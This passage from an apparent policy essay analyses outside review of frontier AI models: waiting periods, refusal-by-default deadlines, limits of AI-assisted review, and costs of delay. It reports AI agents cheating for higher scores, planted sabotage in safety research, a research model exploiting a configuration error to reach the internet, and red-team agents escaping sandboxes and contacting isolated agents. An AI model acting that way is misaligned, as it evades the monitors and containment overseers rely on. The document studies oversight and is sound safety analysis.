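| Wait | Reviews that would fit | Week-long test runs | Failure rate ruled out |
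|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | A narrow test, such as SecureBio's of Astra | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 60 days | Also a three-week attack on a company's monitoring, or the Hugging Face investigation | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 90 days | Also METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 3,600 | 1 in 1,200 |

By the dates in Tech Trenches, METR published its study 85 days after starting work, so it only just fits into 90 days. Even without the writing, it would have taken more than 60 days. The test runs in the table leave no time to read the results, so in practice reviewers would have to stop them a week or two earlier.

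All these figures assume that the reviewers have access on the first day. The Hugging Face investigators waited 12 days for the right data, and a similar delay would use up nearly all of a 14-day review period and a fifth of a 60-day one. Fourteen days could be enough for an embedded team with agreed criteria and a model similar to one it had already reviewed, but not for anyone who still had to negotiate access.

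Waits can also overlap. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. If each had counted as significantly more capable than the last, a 90-day wait would often have left two or three models waiting at once. The same reviewers would have had to divide their time between them, so each model might have received only 30 or 45 days of work during its 90-day wait.

### Objections to the waiting period

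Many critics think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 60 and 14 days in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might take off. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because the company keeps doing research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock contrast this with the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing at the rate their two figures imply, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months.

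The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and Gould and Bostock's figure suggests the real delay would be less than half that.

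These objections are persuasive if the aim is to delay superintelligence, but they matter less if it is to let reviewers examine each model before it helps to build the next. The wait then has to be longer than the review. Sixty days is enough for several useful kinds of review, but 14 days is usually too short.

Some researchers doubt that more time would help reviewers. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. According to Common Dreams (2026), they fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right that nobody can reliably determine these dangers, a longer wait would mainly produce more approvals without reliable evidence of safety when the default is to approve. If the default is to refuse, reviewers who could not tell whether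 a model was dangerous would have to say so, and the model would stay out of use. For the most capable models, that might amount to the kind of ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

Other critics think the wait is too long. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post from Freedom Bunker, calls 60 to 90 days a large share of any laboratory's lead, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true if only one company waits, which probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself. The objection is less convincing against a law, because the second-place laboratory would have to wait just as long after training its own model.

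China is the harder case, since the law would not apply there. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 60-day wait would use up between a third and 70% of that lead, and a 14-day wait between 10% and 20%, according to Gould and Bostock's figures. Amodei proposes combining the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Those controls could slow Chinese laboratories, but the lead may already be smaller than he thinks. Freedom Bunker notes that a model released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

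The objections about the length of the wait partly offset each other. Because research continues on the older model during the wait, the wait does little to slow progress toward superintelligence, but it is also less of a burden on the company. Someone who accepts Gould and Bostock's figures cannot also claim that each 60-day wait stops research for 60 days.

The wait could also apply to the wrong companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column that accuses Amodei of serving Anthropic's interests, includes a complaint about sample legislation that the company circulated. The legislation set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 computing operations in training, about 1% of what today's leading models use. A wait with that threshold could burden many smaller developers whose models pose little of the danger Amodei describes, unless the law also limited the wait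 to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

Compliance may be the hardest problem. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said who will check that it keeps to the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei writes that an evaluator could make that judgment, and he concedes that the public should not rely on big technology companies' self-regulation alone. He proposes a law, but enforcing it would require the same records.

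METR's team at Anthropic could do some of the checking now by comparing a sample of jobs with the company's description of them. A log that nobody can alter, which OpenAI's safety guidelines already recommend for AI agents, would make this much easier, but it would not settle borderline cases. For example, a model that finds a better way to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its tasks to get a high score, has done safety research, but its method may also make the next model more capable.

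The rule also needs to define when the waiting period starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a company can save an unfinished version of a model and start using it weeks earlier. A company could also train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none was significantly more capable. Both loopholes would narrow if the waiting period applied to every saved version and each new model were compared with the last one that had completed a wait or passed a review.

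### A time limit for the laboratory's judge

A trust decision calls for a waiting period, a default of refusal and a deadline by which reviewers must explain themselves. For the laboratory's judge, the rules might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- The clock starts when the reviewers have all the evidence that both sides listed in advance.
- The laboratory waits at least 14 days, even if the early results are good.
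- The reviewers decide by day 30, or say in writing what is missing and take one extension of 30 days.
- If they have still not approved the model by day 60, the answer is no. The laboratory can apply again with new evidence.

Refusal is the better default mainly because a wrong approval is harder to undo. If the reviewers wrongly refuse, the laboratory keeps using people or its previous judge and loses whatever the new one would have added. If they wrongly approve, the laboratory may train a successor with a bad method before anyone notices, and that successor may then judge the next round. The laboratory also holds most of the evidence, so if approval is the default, it gains by handing that evidence over slowly, as Merrell would have gained if Kelsey had let the deadline pass.

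Under this default, reviewers can block a model by doing nothing. They are rarely blamed for delay but are likely to be blamed for a bad approval. The duty to explain by day 30 helps, especially if someone publishes how often each reviewer misses it. A fine or a fee cap would be worse, because the quickest way for reviewers to avoid it is to stop asking questions.

Refusal by default also needs enough reviewers. At nine requests a year, the single team in the queueing example would leave 61% of cases undecided after 60 days, and developers would soon press for automatic approval. With two teams the share falls to 18%, which developers might accept if the reviewers handled the most important models first. Governments that cannot pay for the second team should narrow the range of decisions that need review before they change the default.

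The safety exemption can stay if it doesn't cover the decision to trust the model. During the wait, the laboratory could let its model judge all 1,000 methods, as long as nobody used the verdicts to choose how to train a successor. The reviewers could then compare real verdicts with those of human researchers, and if they approved the model, the laboratory could use its verdicts the same day.

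## Can reviewers use AI to keep up with AI research?

Reviewers may be able to keep up, because AI could speed up checking as well as research. If AI systems can write code, run experiments and read results for researchers, they could do the same for reviewers, so the gap between research and review need not grow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) similarly asks whether models that already help to build their successors can help alignment researchers just as much.

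Chan and colleagues give some reasons for hope. AI tools might oversee research better or more cheaply than people do, and companies can watch AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. They compare AI oversight to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without following every instruction the machine carries out. Programmers can rely on the software that translates their code because it rarely makes mistakes, but nobody has shown that AI reviewers are as reliable.

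### The part of a review that stays slow

Suppose the laboratory that wants its new model to judge 1,000 alignment methods has to go through a ten-week outside review. The table shows how those weeks might be divided, using invented numbers.

| Step | Weeks now | Weeks AI cannot remove | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on access and publication | 1 | 1 | Two organisations have to bargain |
| Reading logs and records | 3 | 0 | AI can read many at once |
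| Writing tests | 2 | 0 | AI can write and debug the code |
| Reproducing key results | 2 | 1 | AI can set up the experiments, but the runs take a fixed time |
| Weighing the evidence | 1 | 1 | People have to reach a judgement and answer for it |
| Drafting the report | 1 | 0 | AI can summarise and draft |

AI can speed up seven of the ten weeks. If it does that work a times as fast, the review takes

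3 + 7/a weeks.

Even if AI did its share instantly, the review would still take three weeks. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The last column of the next table shows the fastest pace of research the review could keep up with, as a multiple of the recent pace. It assumes that a finding about one model holds through three points of progress on the Epoch index.

| Speed of AI on its share | Length of review | Fastest research it can keep up with |
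|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 weeks | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 6.5 weeks | 1.6 |
| 5 times | 4.4 weeks | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 3.7 weeks | 2.8 |
| Instant | 3 weeks | 3.5 |

Most of the time saved comes from making AI five times as fast, which saves more than five weeks. Making it instant would save less than another week and a half.

A fixed share of 30% is not especially pessimistic. OpenAI had the draft for a total of about ten days of the four-week Hugging Face investigation, and faster reading by the investigators would not have shortened that time much.

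Research also has steps that AI can't speed up, such as long training runs, so whether review falls further behind depends on which activity spends a larger share of its time on such steps. Suppose they take 10% of research time and 30% of review time, and AI does everything else instantly. Research would go ten times as fast, and a review that takes ten weeks today would take three. In those three weeks the laboratory would do what used to be 30 weeks of research, three times as much as it does during a review today. If the two shares were equal, the laboratory would do as much research during a review as it does now.

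The hopeful argument therefore works only if reviewers cut their fixed share about as fast as researchers cut theirs. Embedded evaluators and agreements made in advance can reduce the reviewers' fixed share, but AI can't. If the laboratory and its reviewers had already agreed on access and publication, that share would fall from three weeks to two.

### What AI reviewers have caught and missed

Reproducing a result is a promising job for AI because the answer either comes out the same or it doesn't. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that explores scientific data under an expert's guidance, and separate "audit agents" that repeat its analyses. In a genetics project, the system picked out a group of genes whose odds of a link to autoimmune disease were 2.91 times those of other genes. The audit agents used fixed reference lists of genes and got 2.44, so the finding held up. The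 genes had also seemed unusually promising as drug targets, but much of that pattern faded once the audit agents accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already annotated each gene, which the original analysis had overlooked. This example shows that AI can catch a subtle mistake, but it doesn't show how often AI does so.

AI reviewers are worse at telling which mistakes matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computers for its experiments. The original papers' writers then graded the agents' versions as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out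 of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after tests too small to settle anything. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The agents also had to get AI reviews of their drafts. One AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. But it listed the most damaging flaws, such as hand-picked examples, alongside many minor ones. The agents treated them all as about equally serious and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A more lenient AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

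Kirgis and colleagues see signs that AI is better at judging research than at producing it, but they note that they can't be sure, because both papers in their study were bad and the AI reviewer might have rejected good ones too. If they are right, an outside reviewer could use AI to list possible problems but would still need an expert to find the fatal one. Experts took days to grade a single paper in depth, which is why the study covers only two. Human review is also an imperfect standard. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

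Deliberately planted mistakes are harder to find. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that people with AI help fully identified 17% of planted flaws, and three of the best AI models working alone identified 26% to 32%. At those rates, a review that finds no flaws is only weak evidence that the research has none.

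The most encouraging results come from problems that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method and trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. For the seven failures that 28 human researchers also worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per failure while the people could not revise their ideas.

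This suggests that AI can already do useful alignment research when success is measurable. Checking that research relied mostly on benchmarks, so nobody had to read all 1,601 methods to find out which ones worked. People had to choose and validate the benchmarks instead. An outside reviewer could repeat a winning run in half an hour and score it on new tests.

If most of the laboratory's 1,000 methods address failures that a benchmark can measure, the laboratory hardly needs its model as a judge. It needs a judge for failures that nobody can measure yet, but Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to those. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days. Testing for these would require long runs, which would add to the part of a review that AI can't shorten.

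### How much human checking can an AI judge save?

An AI judge's mistakes can badly distort its totals. Suppose a share θ of the items it looks at are good. It approves a share q₁ of the good ones and rejects a share q₀ of the bad ones. The share it approves is then

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, this is an unbiased measure of θ only if the judge is perfect.

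In the laboratory example, the model gets ten of its 1,000 verdicts wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones. It would flag about 58 verdicts, eight of them wrong. Counting every flag as an error would put the model's error rate at almost 6% instead of 1%. But people who check the 58 flagged verdicts will see eight of the ten errors, whereas a random sample of 50 would probably include none. An AI reviewer can therefore help people find errors even if its flags give a poor estimate of the error rate, provided people can recognise a wrong verdict.

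Reviewers can correct the measurement by having people check a random sample of answers and comparing their judgments with the AI's. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this can at best halve the number of answers people need to check if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. For example, if people would otherwise need to check 3,000 answers to measure a model's accuracy precisely enough, they still need to check at least 1,500, even if the AI judges millions more.

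The mathematics works like this. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's scores and the true ones. With the best possible correction, each human-checked answer is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

answers without AI help. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. A simple count shows why such a judge helps so little. If it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, then at least half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually right.

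The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people check a random sample, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It also assumes that the correction is unbiased and uses no knowledge of which questions the judge finds hard. Finally, the judge's accuracy is comparable with the model's only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. This last assumption often fails, since a flaw in a proof can be much easier to spot than the proof was to find. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model could cut the human work to a quarter.

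In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons between chatbots. With right-or-wrong scores, the human work fell by more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

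The theorem applies to measuring a model's average accuracy. It doesn't limit the search for a particular flaw, or tests with known answers, such as the secret cases with planted flaws. It matters most for the laboratory's real verdicts, where nobody knows the right answer until an expert works it out. If the experts' share of the review takes four weeks, an AI judge no better than the model it judges could cut that to two weeks at best.

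### Relying on AI to decide whether to rely on AI

Reviewers who use AI to decide whether an AI system is trustworthy have to trust the AI they use. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that oversight in general has the same problem, because it needs a reliable AI overseer and alignment research is still trying to produce a reliable AI system.

How serious this is depends on what the AI reports. If it points to a line of code that leaks test answers into the training data, a person can check the line without having to trust the AI. But if it reports that it read 1,000 verdicts and found no problem, a person must either trust it or repeat the search. AI is therefore safer to use for finding reasons to refuse than for confirming that there are none.

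The problem grows when reviewers use each model to check the next. If every approval has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is about 60%. In reality the approvals would not be independent, because a wrongly approved model might help judge its successor.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI models doing research honestly, with no hidden aims, could still mislead reviewers with convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they might be discovered only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

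Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so reviewers may think they have more evidence than they do. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in fewer than 1% of cases. If they share a blind spot, all three can miss it in 20% of cases, and their agreement adds no evidence. The safety assessment would then be flawed because somebody counted the reports as independent evidence, even if each report stated its own uncertainty accurately.

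This is a strong reason not to use the reviewed company's own model as the main checker. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had re-run an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. That is somewhat reassuring, but the count includes only cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised.

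Reviewers could use another developer's model instead. It would have different weights, but its developer probably trained it on much of the same text and with similar methods. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges from different model families made errors in the same directions, although its own experiments used only one family. A second developer's model still helps, but agreement between the two models should count for less than agreement between two independent opinions. The company also would not want its confidential records to pass through a rival's computers. Reviewers could avoid this by running an open-weight model on the company's own machines, though it might be less capable.

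An older model with a longer record of good behaviour is less likely to be hiding something new, but it may not understand its successor's work. Dorner and colleagues show that this can bias its judgements as well as add noise. If a weaker model judges several models that get right everything it does and more, it can rank them in exactly the wrong order, because it marks a model down for avoiding its own mistakes. The problem is smaller when the models are close in ability. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retraining closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But those scores also came from an AI-run audit, which covered only the same ten failures.

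Human spot checks are the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on another AI system. People can use them to measure how often the AI reviewer is wrong, and the checks are most useful on the claims that the whole safety case depends on. However, Lermen cites research on other automated systems showing that people check less carefully after the first few results turn out fine. Airport security staff face the same problem, so some scanners occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. Reviewers could similarly plant known errors among the AI's findings and record how many the human checkers catch.

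### Reading summaries instead of records

People could not read everything that a large group of AI agents doing research would produce. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. Even if Lermen's estimate is a hundred times too high, they could read only about 1% of the text. METR's six staff at Anthropic, reading for a full eight-hour day, could read about 720,000 words, or roughly a millionth of what the 10,000 agents would write.

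The ratio would also get worse. Lermen notes that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year. If the number of agents grew at that rate, in four years they would write about a million times as much as the thousand people could read. Overseers would have to rely on AI-written summaries, which would have to leave out more each year.

Much of that text would not be worth reading, because most of an AI agent's output is probably routine. Financial auditors don't look at every receipt either. A random sample is enough to find common problems but much less useful for finding rare ones, so reviewers would want an AI system to read everything and choose what to show them.

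An AI system that chooses what to show has to judge what matters, which the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did poorly. A three-point summary might leave out fatal flaws that a full list would include among trivial ones.

A summary can also drop details that mean little separately. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a weekly summary might reasonably have listed the clogged filters as minor maintenance, without linking them to the hole in the reactor's lid.

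Failed attempts are also likely to be left out. Chen and colleagues point out that their best score for each failure was the highest of about 150 noisy results, so it probably overstates how good the method is. Someone who saw only the winning method and its score would not know to allow for this.

Chen and colleagues' study includes a partial remedy. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out anything needed to repeat the work. A person could then understand a method without reading its code. But because the monitor was also an AI system, somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

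Outside reviewers could ask for the same arrangement and keep access to the full records behind every summary. They could then check a random sample of records for anything serious the summaries left out. If they checked 300 records and found no serious omissions, the same arithmetic as for clean test runs would put the omission rate below about 1 in 100. They could also have a different developer's model summarise the same records without seeing the first summaries, and read the originals wherever the two disagreed.

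Reviewers would need to spend some of their time on the raw records even if the AI summaries were good. Like researchers, they could lose their hands-on knowledge if they handed all the practical work to AI, and after a year of reading only summaries, they might no longer be able to tell when one is wrong.

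## Is the delay caused by review a cost or a safety benefit?

Even with instant AI help, the ten-week review in the last example would still take three weeks. If the laboratory has to wait for the review before using its new model as a judge, it loses three weeks' use of the model. People who think outside review is too slow consider this a harm. Many people who want AI to be developed more carefully would welcome the delay, some even if the reviewers found nothing wrong. A delay can do both harm and good, so the answer depends on how much of each it does.

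### What people lose by waiting

When review delays a model, its benefits arrive later. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly five million a month. A new model would not save most of them at once, because treatments need long trials and then have to reach people. But if each model helps build the next, a month's delay now could also delay the eventual cures by a month.

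Waiting for review can delay safety research too. In Chen and colleagues' study, AI agents overtook the human researchers within hours. A laboratory that could not use its best model for two months would lose a lot of similar work. The loss would be worse if the laboratory kept using an older model to make its models more capable in the meantime.

Rivals may keep working while one company waits for review. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its staff had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If the company that waits is the more careful one, the delay could let a less careful company reach dangerous capabilities first.

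Companies also keep buying chips during a delay. When it ends, they can train with more computing power than they would have had without the delay, so progress may jump instead of rising steadily. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. A longer pause creates a larger overhang. Lermen estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year. At that rate, it would grow by about 22% during a two-month delay and more than triple during a year-long one. Delaying one model for review should cause a smaller jump than a general pause, because the laboratory keeps learning from the models it already uses.

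### What the time is good for

Reviewers and developers can use the delay to find faults, and current models give them better material to study than the models of a few years ago. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

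Bostrom similarly expects safety research to speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Researchers could then test the real system under confined conditions, instead of studying only its precursors, and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, before the easier problems run out. If he is right, a delay does the most good soon after a much more capable system appears. The laboratory's new model is far short of AGI, but a review of it would also come soon after it appears.

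Delay also gives the public time to decide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that by August more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. But public decisions take much longer than reviews. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in the spring, the first compulsory report might not arrive until 2029. A two-month review can do little for public debate unless the reviewers publish something people can debate.

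### A test for a single review

A delay of d months is worth it when

Δp × L > c × d.

Here Δp is how much the delay lowers the chance of disaster, L is what people would lose in the disaster, and c is the cost of each month of delay.

Suppose a disaster would destroy all the benefits at stake, and each month of delay loses 0.1% of them. A two-month review then loses 0.2%, so to be worthwhile it must lower the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. The 0.1% figure assumes that the benefits would otherwise flow steadily for 1,000 months, about 83 years.

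Whether a review can achieve that depends on the product of three probabilities. Say there is a 2% chance that relying on the laboratory's new judge would eventually lead to disaster, a 30% chance that reviewers find the flaw responsible, and a 50% chance that the laboratory fixes it if they do. The review then lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points and is worth a two-month delay. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, people with AI help fully identified 17% of planted flaws. If reviewers found flaws at that rate, the reduction would be 0.17 points, slightly too little to justify the delay. If the laboratory ignored the finding, as Silicon Valley Bank ignored many of its supervisors' findings, the review would achieve nothing.

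The starting risk matters most because people disagree about it widely. If it is 10% rather than 2%, even the weaker reviewers would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, more than four times the reduction they need.

The harm from a review also depends on how long it delays the benefits. That delay may be much shorter than the review, because the laboratory can keep using people or its previous judge in the meantime. If a two-month review delayed the benefits by only two weeks, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.05 points to justify the delay. But delays add up when a rule applies to every new AI model. The 60-day wait in Gould and Bostock's model delayed superintelligence by 126 days.

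A developer and the public can apply this test to the same review and reach different answers. Suppose a company loses 1% of what it has at stake for each month of delay, because rivals take its customers. It would want a two-month review to lower the risk by two percentage points, ten times what the public would ask for. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that actors who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles. This makes it hard to justify leaving the calculation to the developer alone, even if it is honest about the risk.

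### How much longer is worth it?

Reviewers usually find the obvious problems first. Suppose a review could remove at most one percentage point of risk, and each month removes half of what remains. With the same cost of 0.1% a month, the results in percentage points are:

| Length of review | Risk removed | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 months | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
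| 3 months | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 4 months | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

Three months is the best choice here. A nine-month review would still narrowly pass the simple test, even though its last six months add 0.6 points and remove only about 0.12. Reviewers who ask for an extension should therefore say what they expect to learn from the extra month, because what the earlier months achieved doesn't justify it.

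Rivals can change the answer more than diminishing returns do. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley gives illustrative odds of about 80% that things go well if the careful company moves quickly, and 60% if another company does. With those odds, each percentage point that a delay adds to the chance of another company getting there first adds 0.2 points of risk. Without this effect, the two-month review would have to lower the risk by only 0.2 points to be worthwhile. If the delay raised the chance of another company getting there first by five points, the review would have to lower the risk by 1.2 points.

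RogerDearnaley concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet. But by his numbers, the careful company still has a 20% chance of failure, and a review that cut that chance by a tenth would outweigh the ground lost to rivals. The case for review is stronger if rivals have to wait too.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model counts only the remaining years of life of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once then gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that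 it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That model allows only two choices, now or never. In the next one, safety research gradually lowers the risk while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to wait, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

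| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If the research is very slow, waiting may achieve too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

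He then adds the burst of progress he expects once AGI exists. In many of the resulting scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if the results are good and waiting if they are bad. External review could work the same way. Without evidence about its model, a developer may have to wait a long time to be safe, and a convincing test could shorten that wait.

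Bostrom argues against long delays, but nearly every nonzero wait in the table is longer than the reviews in this autumn's disputes. His argument counts more against a rule that makes developers wait months after every model while AGI is still years away, because he thinks safety researchers have less to work with then.

Some of his assumptions exaggerate the harm of a short delay. He assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, or about 0.2% of people a month, so a two-month review would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.06% of the world's population a month. At that rate, the review would have to lower the risk by about 0.12 points, or 0.012 points if AI would have saved only one in ten of the people who died. The difference matters less for long delays, because people now alive would grow older and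 die at a higher rate.

He also doesn't estimate how likely medical research is to slow ageing without superintelligence, though he accepts that such a breakthrough could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

Adding up years of life also has disturbing consequences. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the share of people who die in the launch. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be justified if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, compared with 40 without the launch. Many people who would take a large risk with their own lives would still refuse to allow such a launch. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year of an already long life, which favors somewhat more caution, but they still count only the interests of people now alive.

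If future generations count, a short delay loses almost none of the benefits. If the benefits would last a million years, for example, a two-month delay would lose one part in six million, and almost any useful review would justify the delay. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out that perspective to save space and asks readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

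In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström replies that arguing for faster AI development is abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but this preference depends heavily on the size of the risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe within seven years gains little from an earlier launch. Under Bostrom's formula, such a person should wait if safety research is making progress, and should never launch if the risk is extreme and research cannot lower it.

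### What the delays of 2026 produced

AI companies postponed work four times between August and November for safety reasons. The results give some idea of what a delay of a few weeks can achieve, although none of the companies was waiting for an outside reviewer's approval.

| Delay | Length | What the company found or changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks | Stronger isolation of code, tighter networks and wider monitoring |
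| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days | Previously unknown ways out of its test environments, which it then fixed |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour; no reported fix |
| Anthropic's postponed training | At least six weeks, until January | No reported results yet |

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman says the company always intended to act if capabilities were outstripping safety work.

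According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reduced permanent access rights in its research systems, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and this extra demand continues after the pause. These details mostly describe repairs, so it is hard to tell how serious the original faults were.

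Despite the repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. It patched the software, tightened its network security and resumed training on 1 October.

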